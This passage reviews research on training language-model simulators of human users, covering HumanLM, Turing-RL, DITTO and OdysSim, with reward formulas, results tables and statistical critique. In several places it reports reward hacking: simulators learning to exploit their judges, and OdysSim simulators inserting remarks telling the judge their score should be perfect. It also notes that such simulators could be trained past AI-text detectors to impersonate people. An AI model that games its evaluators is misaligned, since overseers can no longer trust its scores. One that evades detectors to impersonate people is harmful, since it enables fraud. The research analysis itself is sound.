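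Payments to participants totalled at most about $2,800. The cleaned dataset has 5,856 actions, so each cost less than 50 cents in payments, which is below Lambert's price for a single human preference. The rest of the process was more demanding, and included building the extension, waiting four weeks and checking the data for names and addresses.

To protect privacy, the extension also did not save checkout pages, so purchases are inferred from clicks on buttons such as "buy now". The cleaned dataset leaves out scrolling, which made up two thirds of the original actions. The extension had an 8% chance each time of interrupting people to ask why they did things. This produced 604 answers, of which 207 remain after cleaning, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet supplied the missing reasons for training. Neither group of people was a random sample, because the OPeRA participants came through personal contacts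 and Lu and colleagues' customers had volunteered to test a new feature.

For many simulations, researchers cannot get such a record. Therapy sessions, for example, are confidential. An employment office may know which jobs a client applied for, but not which advertisements she read and rejected, or why. A record also covers only what the real person did. If the simulated shopper opens a different product page, nobody knows what the real customer would have done there, which is one reason for Tang, Mi and colleagues to compare whole sessions instead of individual steps.

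Recorded behaviour is scarcest for the questions that make simulation attractive. A researcher who wants to know how job seekers would respond to a new hiring rule can train a simulator on what they did under the old one, and it may reproduce that behaviour very well. But until some region adopts the new rule, there are no recorded responses to it to train on.

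## HumanLM and Turing-RL: judges that see the real reply

In the experiment by Gandhi and colleagues, the simulator learned to exploit the judge even though the judge could see the reference reply. Two methods from 2026 also show the judge the reference reply but give it a different task. In HumanLM, the judge checks whether the simulator has captured the attitude behind a person's reply. In Turing-RL, it tries to tell the person's reply from the simulator's. Both methods use much stronger judges than the 3-billion-parameter model that Gandhi and colleagues used, so the new tasks may not be the only reason for better results.

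### Scoring the attitude behind a reply

Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) begin *HUMANLM* by arguing that SFT partly trains a model on accidents of wording. It teaches the model a person's exact words, but the same person might reject a plan with "bad idea" one day and "not a good start" the next. In one of their examples, a model trained with SFT picks up a user's fondness for emojis but misses the main points of the user's reply.

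HumanLM instead trains the simulator to state six things that may lie behind a reply:

- *belief*: a general assumption about people or the world;
- *goal*: what the writer wants the reply to achieve;
- *value*: what the writer thinks should matter;
- *stance*: agreement or disagreement with a particular claim or person;
- *emotion*: what the writer feels, how strongly and towards whom;
- *communication*: the manner of the reply, such as blunt, sarcastic or built around a personal story.

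Values and stances are separate because they can conflict. Someone who values honesty may still tell a child that Santa Claus is real.

For some training prompts, the simulator generates a description of one of the six for a given person and situation, and a judge scores how well the description fits the reference reply. For others, the simulator generates reasoning and then a full reply, and the judge scores the reply against the reference. GRPO trains the simulator on both kinds of score. In testing, the simulator generates only the reasoning and the reply.

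Scoring the six separately gives clearer feedback. Suppose a comment on a news report about a wildfire expresses sympathy for the victims, opposes the government's policy and is very sarcastic. Three simulated comments might each get one of these right and the other two wrong. They would earn similar scores, but the scores wouldn't show which part of each comment to keep. If the simulator instead states only the commenter's stance, the score measures only how well it matched that stance.

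The judge first extracts one to three key points from the reference reply. It rates how well the simulator's output matches each of them and averages the ratings to get the coverage, C. It then subtracts a penalty, P, for anything unsupported, irrelevant or contradictory:

score = max(0, min(1, C − P))

If a reply scores 1 on one key point and 0.4 on another, C is 0.7. A penalty of 0.3 for an invented detail lowers the score to 0.4. The penalty addresses the weakness in Gandhi and colleagues' measure of information completeness, which did not penalise replies for saying too much.

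### Side-by-side scores and separate judges

The judge scores all four outputs for a prompt in a single call. If it scored them separately, it might give 1.0 to both "direct, without explanation" and "directly mock politicians with sarcasm" as descriptions of the same comment, even though the second is more accurate. Seeing them together makes it easier for the judge to give them different scores, which GRPO needs in order to learn. The judge may be harsher on one prompt's outputs than on another's, but GRPO ignores such differences.

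Wu and colleagues used GPT-5-mini as the judge in training and Claude Haiku 4.5 in testing, so that a simulator that had merely learned GPT-5-mini's quirks would be less likely to do well in the test. For one dataset they added a third judge, Gemini 3 Pro, which ranked the methods in the same order. Using several judges is a better safeguard than GenSim's single judge, but it protects less well against faults in the scoring instructions. The paper gives one set of instructions for these scores, and any loophole in them would remain whichever model applied them.

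### A 16.3% gain on low scores

To test the method, Wu and colleagues assembled Humanual, a collection of 216,000 replies by 26,000 people. It covers comments on BBC and CNN videos, Amazon book reviews, Reddit posts about personal disputes, comments on political blogs, messages to AI assistants and emails from the energy company Enron. An LLM summarised each person's earlier replies into a profile, except in the AI assistant data, which did not identify users precisely enough.

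HumanLM starts from Qwen3-8B. The table shows Haiku's scores, multiplied by 100, for HumanLM and for whichever alternative did best on each dataset.

| Type of reply | Best alternative | HumanLM | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| News comments | 7.92 | 9.55 | 20.6% |
| Book reviews | 13.6 | 18.5 | 36.0% |
| Opinions on personal disputes | 23.8 | 25.6 | 7.6% |
| Political comments | 10.9 | 12.6 | 15.6% |
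| Messages to AI assistants | 5.83 | 6.08 | 4.3% |
| Emails | 5.90 | 6.71 | 13.7% |

The headline gain of 16.3% is the average of the last column. On a 100-point scale, the gains range from 0.25 to 4.9 points. The strongest single alternative averaged 10.4, against 13.2 for HumanLM. Like HumanLM, it reasoned before replying and was trained with GRPO, but only on scores for complete replies, so the comparison is fairly good evidence that scoring the six attitudes helps.

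Nobody knows what a good score would be, so an average of 13 out of 100 may be less bad than it looks. Wu and colleagues didn't ask people to answer the same post twice, a month apart. A person's second reply might well score far below 100 against the first, and that score would be a more realistic target. The average also doesn't show how the scores are spread. A simulator that scores 65 on one reply in five and zero on the rest would also average 13.

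HumanLM's accuracy varied by attitude. On the Reddit disputes, its replies scored 49.9 for stance and 46.9 for values, but only 26.9 for belief and 20.4 for communication. It is much better at taking the same side as the person than at arguing for it as they would. Even before training, the model scored 38.8 for stance, perhaps because one party is clearly at fault in many of these disputes.

SFT averaged 6.5, worse than the untrained model's 9.5. Wu and colleagues report that its replies were often too long and often took the opposite side from the real person. In Gandhi and colleagues' experiment, SFT replies had won almost half of their comparisons with reference replies. But people in that experiment judged which reply was more appropriate, whereas Haiku checks whether a reply matches one individual's. A simulator that reproduces the full variety of human replies will match fewer individuals.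 That variety may explain part of SFT's low score, though the excess length is a fault.

The profiles used in training also matter. In *Persona Dropout Makes Robust User Simulators*, Choi removed each of a profile's five parts from 60% of the training examples, so that the simulator learned to work with incomplete profiles. This raised HumanLM's score on the Reddit disputes by 15%. Given only one part of the profile, the new version kept 86% to 90% of its full-profile score. This is useful for simulating people about whom little is known, but again an LLM judge measured the gain.

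### Comparing the simulator with one's own reply

Wu and colleagues also tested HumanLM on 111 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each participant answered questions about their values and communication style so that an LLM could build a profile of them. They then read a Reddit post about a personal dispute and wrote a reply of at least 40 words. They compared their own reply with replies from HumanLM, the untrained model and the GRPO alternative, all with reasoning.

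This is an unusually good way to check a simulator because the participants had just given their own responses, which an outside rater could only guess. Payments were $9 per task, or about $1,000 in total.

HumanLM's reply was the most similar to the participant's own in 46 of the 111 cases (41.4%), compared with 34 (30.6%) for the untrained model and 31 (27.9%) for the GRPO alternative. The 95% interval for HumanLM's share is about 32% to 51%, which includes the one third expected if all three simulators were equally good. Tests on the full similarity ratings, which contain more information than the choice of a winner, favour HumanLM more clearly, with p = 0.028 against the untrained model and p = 0.003 against the GRPO alternative. These tests are one-sided, meaning they test only whether HumanLM is better. Two-sided tests would roughly double the p-values and put the comparison with the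 untrained model just above 0.05.

*HumanLM* gives two different figures for the share of participants who found the model's reply mostly similar or nearly identical to their own, 55.9% in the introduction and 68.6% in the results section. The lower figure is probably correct, since 62 of 111 participants is 55.9%, while no whole number out of 111 gives 68.6%. The ICML conference page for the paper mentions only 37 participants. As 111 is three times 37, perhaps 37 people each made three comparisons. If so, the comparisons are not independent, and the true p-values would probably be higher than reported.

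The procedure may also have favoured HumanLM. Before seeing the simulated replies, participants had to describe the stance, emotion, belief, value, goal and communication style of their own reply. HumanLM trains on these six attitudes, and participants who had just written about them might have given them extra weight. The descriptions could also have been used to test HumanLM's claims about people's inner states. During training, the judge infers those states from the reply, so it can't check whether the writer held the belief that the simulator states. Participants had written down their beliefs, but Wu and colleagues do not report how often the simulator's stated beliefs matched them.

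HumanLM's advantage may not extend far beyond such tasks. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that a version trained on the Reddit opinions scored only 46.9 out of 100 for similarity to human users in customer-service role-play.

### Which reply is the real one?

HumanLM still rewards the simulator for matching one particular reply. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang et al., June 2026) introduces Turing-RL, which aims for a reply that the person could equally well have written. The judge reads some of the person's earlier messages, the current conversation and two possible replies, one real and one simulated, in random order. It then rates which reply is real on a scale from 1 to 7. Once the rating is corrected for the order, 1 means the judge confidently picks the real reply, 4 means it can't tell, and 7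 means it confidently picks the simulated one.

If s is this rating, the reward is

r = (min(s, 5) − 1) / 6

A simulated reply that the judge rates as very unlikely to be real (s = 2) earns a reward of (2 − 1)/6 = 0.17. At s = 4, the reward is 0.50. A score of 7 is capped at 5, so the reward is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67, the same as for a 5 or a 6.

Wang and colleagues capped the reward because a simulated reply can't be more human than a human one. If the judge rates it as certainly more human, the simulator has probably learned to produce something the judge overrates, as happened in their early experiments. With the cap, a 7 earns no more than a 5. The cap also favours consistency. A simulator that always gets a 4 earns 0.50, while one that gets a 1 half the time and a 7 half the time earns an average of only 0.33, although both have an average rating of 4.

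The judge scores each reply on set criteria, and the score determines the rating. A reply earns up to one point each for responding to a sensible part of the conversation, having a goal that suits the person, and matching the person's style and length. The judge then deducts points for four faults: copying earlier text, speaking from the wrong person's point of view, attacking a claim that nobody made, and sounding like an AI assistant. Some of the instructions are very specific, such as a warning about abbreviations like "'em", and may have been written in response to tricks that earlier versions of the simulator had learned.

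In one example from the training data, a user asks an AI assistant where rain comes from, and the assistant explains and offers to say more about the water cycle. The real user's next message is "is it safe to drink the rain", whereas the simulator asks what the water cycle is. The judge gives the simulated message 1.0 for relevance and 0.7 for its goal, and the real one 0.9 for both. The scores differ most on style, where the simulated message gets 0.3 and the real one gets 1.0, because the simulator used a capital letter and a question mark, while this user writes in lower case and often leaves out question marks. The simulated message totals 2.0 and the real one 2.8, which makes the rating 3 and the reward 0.33.

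### Four ways to train the same simulator

Wang and colleagues used two sets of conversations. *Chat* consists of people's conversations with AI assistants, and *Reddit* consists of discussions on that forum. The simulator, Qwen3-8B, saw two to four earlier conversations or two to six earlier threads for each person, along with a short profile that an LLM had written from them. The researchers first trained it with SFT on real replies, each preceded by reasoning that Qwen3-8B had made up after seeing the reply. Starting from this model, they used GRPO with three different rewards on a separate group of users:

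- the *similarity* reward, which scores how well a simulated reply matches the content of the real one;
- the *log-probability* reward, which measures how probable the simulator's reasoning makes the real reply;
- the *Turing* reward.

The similarity reward comes from HumanLM, but it scores only complete replies and leaves out the six attitudes. The experiment therefore compares Turing-RL with only one part of HumanLM.

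The judge used in training was Qwen3.5-397B, a model about fifty times larger than the simulator. Three passes through the 4,174 chat examples, with four candidate replies each, required about 50,000 ratings. These would cost under $500 at Lambert's price of less than a cent per LLM judgement. Human judgements in the final test cost 80 cents each, so the same ratings from people would have cost about $40,000.

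For the main comparison, another LLM, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rated the replies with the same 1-to-7 method. It rated Turing-RL's replies higher than every other model's on both datasets, by a large margin on chat. The similarity reward did not significantly improve the rating over SFT alone. Two much larger models, GPT-5 and Qwen3.5-397B, did little better than the untrained Qwen3-8B, because their replies tended to be long, polished and cautious.

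When Sonnet scored similarity to the real reply instead, Turing-RL did about as well as the model trained for similarity, so training for indistinguishability didn't make the content less similar. But the scores were very low, at about 5 out of 100 for Turing-RL on chat and 3 on Reddit, which means a reply can pass as the person's own while saying something quite different from what the person said.

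The experiments with profiles support this. When Wang and colleagues gave the simulator only the short profile of a person's habits and withheld the person's earlier messages, its Turing ratings hardly changed, so the profile was enough for it to sound like that person. But it became worse at reproducing the content of the real replies.

Turing-RL also did best on a type of conversation it had not trained on, in which people ask an assistant to do tasks such as booking a taxi. Its average rating there was 3.86, compared with 3.65 for the similarity reward and 3.27 for SFT.

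### The log-probability baseline

The log-probability reward did worst of the three in Sonnet's ratings. Wang and colleagues tested a reduced version of the approach that worked best for Gandhi and colleagues, so this result isn't direct evidence against the full version. They dropped the SFT term from the original gradient and kept only the term that rewards useful reasoning, because this made training Qwen3-8B more stable.

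Without the SFT term, the method has no direct way to improve the simulator's replies. The reward depends on the reasoning and the real reply, not on the reply the simulator writes, so a good reply and a bad one that follow identical reasoning earn the same reward. Training can therefore change how the simulator reasons, but the training signal for how to word a reply after that reasoning is noise, which averages out over many samples. The simulator learned something about wording in the earlier SFT stage, but the original method keeps training it on wording throughout.

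The training setups also differ in smaller ways. Wang and colleagues sampled 4 outputs per prompt instead of 16 and kept a small penalty for moving away from the starting model. Gandhi and colleagues had removed that penalty because larger values made training collapse. Wang and colleagues also divided the log-probability by the length of the real reply. On its own this shouldn't matter, because GRPO cancels any factor that a whole group shares.

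We can therefore conclude little about the full method from this result. A fair comparison would restore the SFT term, perhaps with a smaller weight if stability was the problem.

### What 360 people chose

For the human test, Wang and colleagues recruited 360 people through Prolific. Each participant read the earlier messages of ten users and, for each user, chose which of two replies was real. Each combination of model and dataset had 60 participants and 600 judgements, six for each of 100 users. The researchers left out the log-probability model because Sonnet had already rated it below the other two models trained with GRPO. The test cost about $2,880.

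| Training | Win rate on chat | Win rate on Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 49% | 41% |
| Similarity reward | 50% | 52% |
| Turing reward | 57% | 50% |

Each win rate has a margin of error of 5 or 6 percentage points, or slightly less for SFT and similarity on Reddit.

For each of the 100 users, Wang and colleagues calculated how much more often people chose Turing-RL's reply than another model's. They then calculated how often an average difference at least as large as the observed one would arise if the sign of each user's difference were random. On chat, Turing-RL beat both SFT (p = 0.044) and the similarity reward (p = 0.022). On Reddit, it beat SFT (p = 0.0095), but its difference from the similarity reward could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.61).

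Running four separate tests makes it more likely that at least one will look significant by chance. Under the strict Bonferroni correction, the threshold drops from 0.05 to 0.0125, and only the Reddit result against SFT passes. The similarity reward had about the same lead over SFT on Reddit, so this result doesn't favour the Turing reward in particular. The only evidence that the Turing reward is better than the similarity reward comes from chat, and it is suggestive but not strong.

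The 57% win rate also may not be the best result in the table. Wang and colleagues want simulated replies that people can't tell from real ones, which would give a win rate of 50%. SFT and the similarity reward already achieve that on chat. People chose Turing-RL's replies more often than the real users' replies, and Sonnet's average rating for them was also too high, at about 4.3 when it should not exceed 4. This is a mild form of the problem the cap was meant to prevent.

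This may be because the simulator has become more typical than real people. Suppose again that 60% of similar job seekers apply for a vacancy, and that a judge rates applying as slightly more in character than not applying. It gives a 4 when the real and simulated person make the same choice, a 5 when only the simulated person applies, and a 3 when only the real person applies. A simulator that applies 60% of the time then averages 4.0, but one that always applies averages 4.4 (0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 5), even though it leaves out the 40% who wouldn't apply.

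Lowering the cap to 4 would not solve this. The simulator that always applies would still get a 4 every time, while the one with the correct mix would average 3.76. The judge sees one pair at a time, and no single pair shows that everybody is applying. A judge that saw twenty real replies to the same advertisement next to twenty simulated ones could detect this. Wang and colleagues did not measure the variety of the simulator's replies, so it is unclear how far this happened in practice. Wu and colleagues leave diversity to future work.

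A win rate near 50% can also mean that the raters were guessing, and this is a particular concern for the Reddit results. Wang and colleagues note that people took 43% longer over each Reddit judgement than over each chat judgement, and they advise treating the human test as a check on broad trends.

### Were the crowd workers worse than the judge?

The human results favoured Turing-RL less clearly than Sonnet's ratings had, so Wang and colleagues compared how often people and Sonnet correctly identified the real reply, using 50 users from each dataset. The human answer was the majority choice of about six raters. A Sonnet rating below 4 counted as choosing the real reply, and one above 4 as choosing the simulated one. Sonnet matched or beat the human majority in most cases. On Turing-RL's chat replies, the two did about equally well.

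This comparison is more meaningful than measuring how often a judge agrees with people, because it has a correct answer. It shows that a judge can detect signs of machine writing that hurried readers miss. But several features of the comparison favour Sonnet.

The researchers excluded ratings of exactly 4, so Sonnet could in effect abstain by giving a 4, while people had to choose. In the chat data, which had about seven test replies per user, the judge's vote for a user may also have combined ratings of several replies, whereas the six people all voted on the same reply. With only 50 users per dataset, a difference of ten percentage points could easily be due to chance.

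The conditions also made it hard for the human raters to do well. The researchers estimated in the consent form that ten users would take half an hour, and they paid participants $6. In that time, participants were supposed to read about 13,000 words of chat or 17,000 words of Reddit discussion. This would take 54 or 70 minutes at an ordinary 240 words a minute, so people who kept to the estimate must have skimmed. The researchers excluded participants who failed too many comprehension questions, but these were about things like the user's main topic or latest message, not how the user wrote. Friends of the user, or raters with an hour to spend on each person, might well have done better than Sonnet.

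More importantly, Sonnet had no clear advantage on Turing-RL's chat replies, where the simulator had trained against a similar judge with much the same criteria. A judge that recognises ordinary simulated text well may be no better than a crowd worker once a simulator has learned what the judge rewards. This case matters most to anyone using a judge to measure the effect of training. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a simulator could learn to exploit the judge's blind spots, and they call for closer study of where judges and people disagree.

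Spotting the real reply is also a different skill from judging fidelity. In the rain example, the judge could identify the real message by its missing capital letter alone, without an accurate picture of how often people change the subject or what they ask about when they do.

### The risk of impersonation

A simulator that people can't distinguish from a particular person can also be used to impersonate that person. Wang and colleagues warn that someone could use such a model to fabricate messages from real individuals or commit large-scale fraud. Their data came from public forums and people who had consented to research, and they intend the simulators for studying behaviour in aggregate. They recommend safeguards such as watermarking the simulated text and developing programs that detect AI writing.

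The risk is greater because the method needs little information. A few conversations or forum threads were enough, and many people have published far more under their own names. The base model has eight billion parameters, so it can run on a good home computer, where nobody can force the user to keep a watermark.

Detection programs face a more basic difficulty, because a simulator can be trained to get past them. The judge in Turing-RL is already a detector of simulated text used this way, and anyone with access to a better detector could use it as the next judge. Keeping the detector private would make this harder, but it would also prevent most people from checking the messages they receive.

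## DITTO: training on written criticism

In the rain example, Turing-RL's judge marked the simulated message down for its capital letter and question mark, but the simulator was trained only on the resulting reward of 0.33. From that number alone, it could as easily have learned to change the topic as the punctuation. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, May 2026) similarly argues that a bare number such as 0.6 gives little idea of whether a simulated user's fault was excessive politeness, say, or predictability. Its method, DITTO, has the judge explain what was wrong, lets the simulator try again using the explanation, and trains on both attempts.

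*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) describes written criticism as more informative than a thumbs-up and says it takes less work to write than a full corrected answer. The paper reports experiments that trained models on puzzles, competition mathematics and creative writing.

### Two attempts at every answer

For each prompt, q, DITTO does the following:

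1. The simulator writes G answers, called drafts.
2. The judge gives each draft a score and a written criticism, h.
3. For each draft, the simulator writes a refined answer, this time with h added to the prompt.
4. The judge scores the refined answers, or a program does if the task has a correct answer.
5. GRPO trains the simulator on all 2G answers together.

The advantage of an answer with reward r is

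A = (r − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all 2G rewards, so drafts and refined answers compete in a single group.

Suppose the payroll clerk, whose minimum wage is €2,400, receives an offer of €2,050. The simulator writes two drafts, and the judge criticises the first for ignoring his minimum and the second for not mentioning pay. The rewards below are invented.

| Answer | Reward | Advantage |
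|---|---|---|
| Draft 1: he accepts at once | 0.2 | −1.34 |
| Refined 1: he asks for €2,400 and a few more days | 0.8 | +1.34 |
| Draft 2: he asks for a few more days | 0.6 | +0.45 |
| Refined 2: he demands €3,000 and lectures the employer on inflation | 0.4 | −0.45 |

The joint group's scores have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.22. With the two drafts alone, GRPO would have given an advantage of +1 to asking for more time and −1 to the other draft, but the joint group contains a better answer than either. The joint group also helps when all the drafts get the same score, a case in which the model learns nothing under plain GRPO. If both drafts scored 0.4 and both refined answers 0.7, the advantages would be −1 for the drafts and +1 for the refined answers.

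The simulator wrote the counter-offer with the criticism in its prompt, but training makes the counter-offer more probable after q *alone*, so the finished simulator needs no criticism. This departs slightly from standard GRPO, whose ratio, ρ, compares an answer's probability under the updated model with its probability under the model that produced it. DITTO leaves the criticism out of both probabilities, so the ratio doesn't correct for the refined answers having come from a different prompt.

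DITTO adds a second GRPO loss to the first, to make the simulator better at using criticism. This loss compares the refined answers only with one another. In the example, the counter-offer would get +1 and the lecture −1.

### Why not copy the better answer?

In GenSim and YuLan-OneSim, a judge can write the better action, and SFT trains the simulator to copy it. DITTO's simulator writes its own revision, so it should pick up less of the judge's style. DITTO also uses a reward to decide whether to make each revision more or less likely. SFT on both refined answers above would train the simulator to copy both the lecture on inflation and the counter-offer, whereas DITTO makes the lecture less likely.

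The judge still decides what counts as better, no matter who writes the revision. If it treats every acceptance of a low offer as a mistake, the simulator will learn to refuse low offers.

Sun and colleagues compared DITTO with several alternatives in SOTOPIA. They show the results as training curves, so the ranking of the methods is clearer than the size of the differences between them.

*ERL*, the variant closest to SFT, imitates only second attempts that pass a filter, and it did worse than DITTO. Sun and colleagues suspect that it became unstable because it doesn't normalise the noisy rewards.

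*SDPO*, a distillation method, takes the simulator's own draft and shifts the probability of each token towards what the same model would assign if it had read the criticism, without using a separate set of refined answers. In SOTOPIA it collapsed on most dimensions, and combining it with GRPO helped but still trailed DITTO. Yet in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), SDPO had substantially outperformed GRPO on scientific reasoning, tool use and programming. Perhaps it did worse in SOTOPIA because a judge's opinion of a conversation is less reliable than an error message from a failed program, and SDPO on its own doesn't check whether following the feedback improved the answer. Distillation can still work with subjective feedback. The Salt's *Rich Feedback Outperforms Scalar Rewards on Open-Ended Tasks*, a newsletter article, describes a method that distils written guidance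 and generally beats rubric scores on open-ended requests.

Without DITTO's second loss, the simulator improved early but then levelled off. With the full method, refined answers remained better than drafts by a growing margin, so the criticism was still useful as the drafts improved.

### What the judge writes

In one of the printed SOTOPIA examples, a seller wants at least $17.30 from a buyer called Samuel. At the first training step, the judge criticises the seller for repeated dismissals and cutting remarks such as "Don't waste my time again". By step 100, the seller is proposing $15 plus bonuses, and the judge criticises the offers as too convoluted for a buyer who wants to pay cash with no extra conditions.

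The criticism became more specific as the seller's mistakes changed. The scores rose from 1 to 3 for the seller's goal, from −1 to 1 for the relationship and from 2 to 6 for knowledge, but believability stayed at 7, the financial score fell from 0 to −2, and the seller still didn't make a sale. All of the advice is about negotiating better, and none of it would preserve the share of real sellers who are rude and fail to sell.

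The later criticism describes what a relationship score of +4 or +5 would require. This is useful coaching, but it also shows the simulator how the judge awards points. In *OdysSim*, a June 2026 successor by largely the same group, Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that simulators trained on SOTOPIA sometimes inserted remarks aimed at the judge, such as a claim that the relationship score should be perfect. An LLM detector found such behaviour in roughly 20% to 25% of cases, and a penalty brought the rate close to zero. The researchers didn't test whether written criticism had encouraged it. The penalty applies only to behaviour the detector recognises, so subtler appeals could remain.

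### Results on ten tasks

Sun and colleagues also built SOUL, a suite of ten tasks with training and test data. They started from Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct and used GPT-5-nano as the judge, except for CoSER, where GPT-5.4 gave more stable scores. The first six tasks in the table have a correct answer, while an LLM judge provides all or part of the score for the other four.

| Task | What the simulator does | Base | GRPO | DITTO | GPT-5.4 |
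|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FanToM | Works out who knows what in a group conversation | 0.780 | 0.940 | 0.950 | 0.900 |
| HiToM | Tracks what one person thinks another believes | 0.580 | 0.770 | 0.780 | 0.700 |
| ToMi | Recognises false beliefs | 0.680 | 0.820 | 0.930 | 0.880 |
| LifeChoices | Picks the decision a character made in a novel | 0.670 | 0.690 | 0.800 | 0.870 |
| Mistakes | Picks the wrong answer that fits a pupil's misconception | 0.460 | 0.580 | 0.560 | 0.570 |
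| TwinVoice | Picks the reply that fits a particular person | 0.430 | 0.470 | 0.610 | 0.640 |
| CoSER | Plays characters from novels | 0.435 | 0.541 | 0.512 | 0.659 |
| SOTOPIA | Pursues a private goal in conversation | 0.277 | 0.423 | 0.470 | 0.300 |
| MirrorBench | Writes the user's side of a chat with an AI | 0.547 | 0.683 | 0.713 | 0.536 |
| UserLLM | Writes one message from a user | 0.469 | 0.863 | 0.930 | 0.575 |
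| **Average** | | **0.533** | **0.678** | **0.726** | **0.663** |

DITTO's average score is 36% higher than the base model's, and it beats GPT-5.4 on six tasks. But plain GRPO accounts for three quarters of the gain (0.145 of 0.193), and training on written criticism adds the remaining 0.048.

Sun and colleagues' results don't support their claim that criticism helps most with subjective, generative and multi-turn tasks. DITTO outscored GRPO by an average of 6.0 points out of 100 on the six tasks with a correct answer and by 2.9 on the other four. The three largest gains were on TwinVoice, LifeChoices and ToMi, and the first two are multiple-choice.

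GPT-5-nano, the judge, averaged only 0.469 on the tasks itself, below the untrained simulator. On TwinVoice it scored 0.230, slightly worse than guessing among four options, yet DITTO beat GRPO there by 14 points. If the judge had the correct answer when it wrote its criticism, it could have given useful feedback even on tasks it did poorly on itself. It might also have simply steered the second attempt to the right option, which would help explain the large gains on multiple-choice tasks.

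Sun and colleagues tested about 100 items per task, so the margin of error on an accuracy score can be nearly 10 points. GRPO's lead on Mistakes is two questions. Its lead on CoSER, 0.541 to 0.512, is harder to interpret because the judge there deducts points for each flaw it finds. In OdysSim, Zhou and colleagues found that rewards of this type distorted reply length, since a judge can find fewer faults in a short, generic reply. They replaced the flaw count with a rubric.

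A task with a correct answer doesn't necessarily measure fidelity either. People misjudge what others believe, so a simulator that never does so isn't necessarily more human. One part of UserLLM has a particularly questionable rule that users should ask questions rather than answer them. In one example, a simulated user has asked where one would find a bee gathering pollen and has listed some options. The assistant says it isn't sure and asks what the user thinks. GPT-5.4, playing the user, replies "field of flowers" and scores zero, though plenty of real people would have said the same.

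### Keeping secrets

In SOTOPIA, the judge's scores for keeping secrets got worse during training with plain GRPO, while DITTO preserved them better. Sun and colleagues argue that GRPO combines the scores for all dimensions into one number, in which a leaked secret carries little weight, whereas a written criticism can point out the leak.

This is a plausible advantage of criticism, and it would matter for a simulated patient or employee with something to hide. However, the measurement is weak because GPT-4's ratings agreed with people's less on secrets than on any other SOTOPIA dimension. SDPO also scored well on secrets even though its scores on most other dimensions collapsed, perhaps because a character who contributes little to a conversation is unlikely to reveal a secret.

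### Did people notice the improvement?

No human raters tested DITTO's gains. Sun and colleagues list earlier human checks of the judges used in the four judge-scored benchmarks, but found none for UserLLM. In the CoSER check, GPT-4o's assessments agreed with people's 68.6% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 77.5%. BLEU, a simple measure of word sequences that match the original dialogue, agreed with people 75.3% of the time. None of these checks measured how well GPT-5-nano agrees with people about a simulator trained on GPT-5-nano's criticism. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that judges can share biases, and they leave correcting these with human feedback to future work.

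OdysSim compares its final model with real people, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of written criticism. The model first trained on 21.4 million interactions, then learned from simulators trained on 23 separate tasks, only seven of which used written criticism. In 165 customer-service tasks, it reacted to the assistant much as people did, scoring 93.2 against 93.5 for people. On an overall index of similarity to human users, it scored 75.4, compared with 92.7 for people and 71.4 for Qwen3-8B-Instruct without this training. Applying a version of the recipe to that Qwen model left its score at 71.4, so the extra training produced no overall gain in that case.

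### The price of a second attempt

Sun and colleagues used eight drafts per prompt. DITTO therefore needs 16 answers, 16 scores and eight criticisms for each prompt, while plain GRPO needs eight answers and eight scores. A run of 100 steps with 64 prompts each would require 102,400 scores instead of 51,200. At Lambert's price for LLM judgements, the scores would cost up to about $1,000 instead of $500. The criticisms would cost extra, even if the judge wrote them in the same call as the scores, because they are longer.

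The increase is greater in SOTOPIA, where each answer is a whole conversation of up to 20 turns. If another LLM plays the partner, eight more conversations mean up to 80 more calls to that LLM per prompt. For a multiple-choice task, a program can score the answers, so plain GRPO needs no judge and every criticism adds computation. A general simulator may also need many such runs. According to FriendliAI's *Ditto 8B* page, the released model combines several simulators that each specialised in one task.

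This also complicates the comparison with GRPO, because DITTO trained on twice as many answers per prompt. Running GRPO with 16 drafts would show how much of the 0.048 gain came from the criticism and how much from the larger group.

Human raters could write the criticisms instead. An employment adviser, for example, might find it easier to explain what is wrong with the clerk's reply than to write a better one. But the same run would need 51,200 criticisms, which would take about 1,700 hours at two minutes each, and training would have to pause at every step while raters wrote a new batch.

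## Biases of judges and human raters, and a study with 451 people

OdysSim scored 75.4 for similarity to human users, against 92.7 for people, on an index that Zhou and colleagues built for *Mind the Sim2Real Gap*. To build it, they recruited 451 people to play the customer in τ-bench, a test of AI customer service agents in which an LLM normally plays that part. Each participant received a role, such as a traveller who needs a one-way ticket from New York to Seattle, and wrote to the service agent until the matter seemed finished. Three people and 31 LLM simulators played the customer in each of the 165 tasks, which were set at an airline and a retailer. The service agent always ran on GPT-5.2.

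### An index of similarity to people

Zhou and colleagues counted habits, such as the share of a customer's messages that contain a polite word. If the figure is m for a simulator and h for people, then

similarity = 100 · 2 · min(m, h) / (m + h)

which is 100 when the two are equal. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3%, so it scores 48 for politeness. Only 1.0% of its messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's, which gives 7.

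Averaging such figures produces four scores, which cover communication style, how the customer gives out information, clarification, and reactions to errors. A fifth score measures whether the agent succeeds about as often with the simulator as with people on tasks of similar difficulty. The sixth measures how closely an LLM's answers to a satisfaction survey match people's. The index is the plain average of the six. When Zhou and colleagues compared their three groups of participants with one another, the average was 92.7, so 92.7 is a more sensible target than 100.

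| Customer | Style | Information | Clarification | Reaction to errors | Task outcomes | Ratings | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 91.9 | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 74.3 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 82.8 | 72.1 | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.2 | 70.9 | 75.4 | 74.8 | 87.5 | 73.3 | 69.5 |
| CoSER-8B | 37.8 | 71.5 | 71.6 | 69.9 | 89.1 | 63.3 | 67.2 |
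| UserLM-8B | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 86.0 | 67.4 | 62.0 |
| HumanLike-7B | 35.7 | 55.0 | 51.6 | 65.9 | 78.0 | 72.8 | 59.8 |
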